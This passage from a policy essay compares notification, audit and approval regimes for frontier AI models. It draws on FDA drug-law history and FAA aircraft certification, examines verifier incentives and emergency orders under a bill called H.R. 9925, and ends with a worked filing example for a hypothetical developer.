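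American drug law developed this way. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) recounts that Congress responded with a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to refuse a new drug, much like notification with a waiting period. After the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962 and required trials of safety and effectiveness.

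The history supports Belfield's view that a light system can become stricter. It is also a reason not to rely on this happening, because both times Congress acted only after people had been harmed.

### Certification as in aviation

Salvador would therefore build approval in from the start, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new types of aircraft. The authority would do the certifying instead of the developer. Above a compute threshold, a developer would need authorisation to train, based on its timetable, its estimates of how capabilities will progress, and verified safety and security measures. During supervised training, the authority would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the finished model passed, the authority would issue a card stating where and how the developer may deploy it.

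This order is much better than the one in early drafts of SB 1047, which let a developer certify a model's safety before training it. Salvador leaves the final conclusion until there is a model to examine. Aviation's safety record is also impressive. By Salvador's count, American commercial aviation, with more than ten million flights a year, had caused only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication.

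Engineers know how to test whether a wing will break, but Salvador concedes that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would show a model is ready for release, or reliable experiments for each of them, and recommends urgent work on both. Until both improve, the authority would often have to approve or refuse a model on inconclusive evidence. A developer might also use an unapproved model internally, where the authority would struggle to notice.

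### Can the reviewers be trusted?

An auditor who tests a model faces the same limits of measurement as the developer, but an independent auditor has no preferred result. H.R. 9925 also requires verifiers to report any limits on their access, so readers can at least tell a thorough assessment from a restricted one.

Fathom replies that verifiers should compete to improve their methods, and lose their licences if their work doesn't hold up in practice. This competition needs frequent results, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose clients of a careful verifier have a 0.5 percent chance of disaster each year, and clients of a careless one have a 1 percent chance. After ten years, the careful verifier has a 95 percent chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 90 percent chance, so the record hardly distinguishes them. The Under Secretary would learn more by having a second organisation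 repeat some of the work, which the bill allows.

The bill also gives verifiers an incentive to recommend too much. A verifier can keep its licence after a client's model turns out to be inadequately controlled, provided it identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the client ignored. A cautious verifier may therefore recommend every precaution it can think of, which could make the few that matter hard to find.

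A further problem is that developers choose and pay their own verifiers. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly when someone other than the plant they audited chose them, paid them and rechecked their readings. H.R. 9925 allows rechecks and bans fees that depend on the audit result, but it still lets the developer choose and pay its verifier. A verifier whose only large client was Brackwell could hardly afford to lose its business. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how independent the verifiers are. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund would protect their independence better, even in an industry with few clients.

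The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic risks unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would accept the work, since one claim could bankrupt a small organisation. But a verifier that was merely careless would keep its immunity, so the threat of losing its licence would be nearly the only deterrent against carelessness.

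Companies worry that officials may be slow or arbitrary in deciding approvals. H.R. 9925 partly addresses this in its rules for emergency orders. Each order must state what would end it, and a company that applies for a hearing within ten days must get a decision within 30 days of applying. The government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Even so, a first order can last 45 days, which could cost Larkfield $216 million in idle chips. Courts generally can't review a first order until a final order replaces it, so Larkfield might lose most of that money before a judge heard its case, even if the case was strong.

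Critics say notification gives false comfort, because people may assume the government has checked a model when its developer has only filed a form. Printing "The authority has not reviewed this model" on the receipt would help. Audits and approvals can mislead people even more, since they look like proof of safety. A compliance audit that finds Larkfield has "substantially complied" with a weak framework may reassure the public more than it should.

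### Six items in one filing

Suppose Larkfield trains another model on its 100,000 chips and plans to publish the parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. The company must tell the authority six things during the project. Whether each needs a signature, an audit or consent depends mainly on whether the officer can know the answer and whether anyone could repair the damage from a wrong answer.

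| Item | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of the chips | Signature | An inspector can count them |
| Planned training compute, as a range | Signature | Engineers can calculate it, and logs can later confirm it |
| All results from a required set of danger tests | Signature and audit | The officer can vouch for the list; an outsider should repeat some of the tests |
| Protection of the parameters against theft | Audit | A specialist has to try to break in |
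| Compliance with the safety framework | Audit | It depends on thousands of small acts that the officer never saw |
| Publication of the parameters after the model exceeds a danger limit | Consent, based on a safety case | Nobody can recall the copies |

An audit suits the fourth item better than a consent requirement, even though theft is also irreversible. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels proposed by RAND, a research organisation. That level is the one likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. If the law had required it for consent, every frontier developer would have had to stop at once. An audit would have shown officials how far each company had to go, and they could then have set a deadline for improvements.

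The sixth item needs a definite trigger, or the authority could demand consent for any release it disliked. The law might require consent if the model solves at least five of the 40 hacking tasks. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a rule based on dangerous abilities discourages companies from looking for them. The tests must therefore be compulsory, and an outsider should run the ones that decide whether Larkfield needs consent.

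If the model solves four tasks, Larkfield can publish it after filing the results. If it solves nine, the company has to submit a safety case and wait for the authority's decision. The authority should answer within a fixed period and give written reasons for any refusal, which Larkfield could challenge in court. In the meantime, Larkfield could still offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and switch the model off, and could use its 100,000 chips to start the next run.
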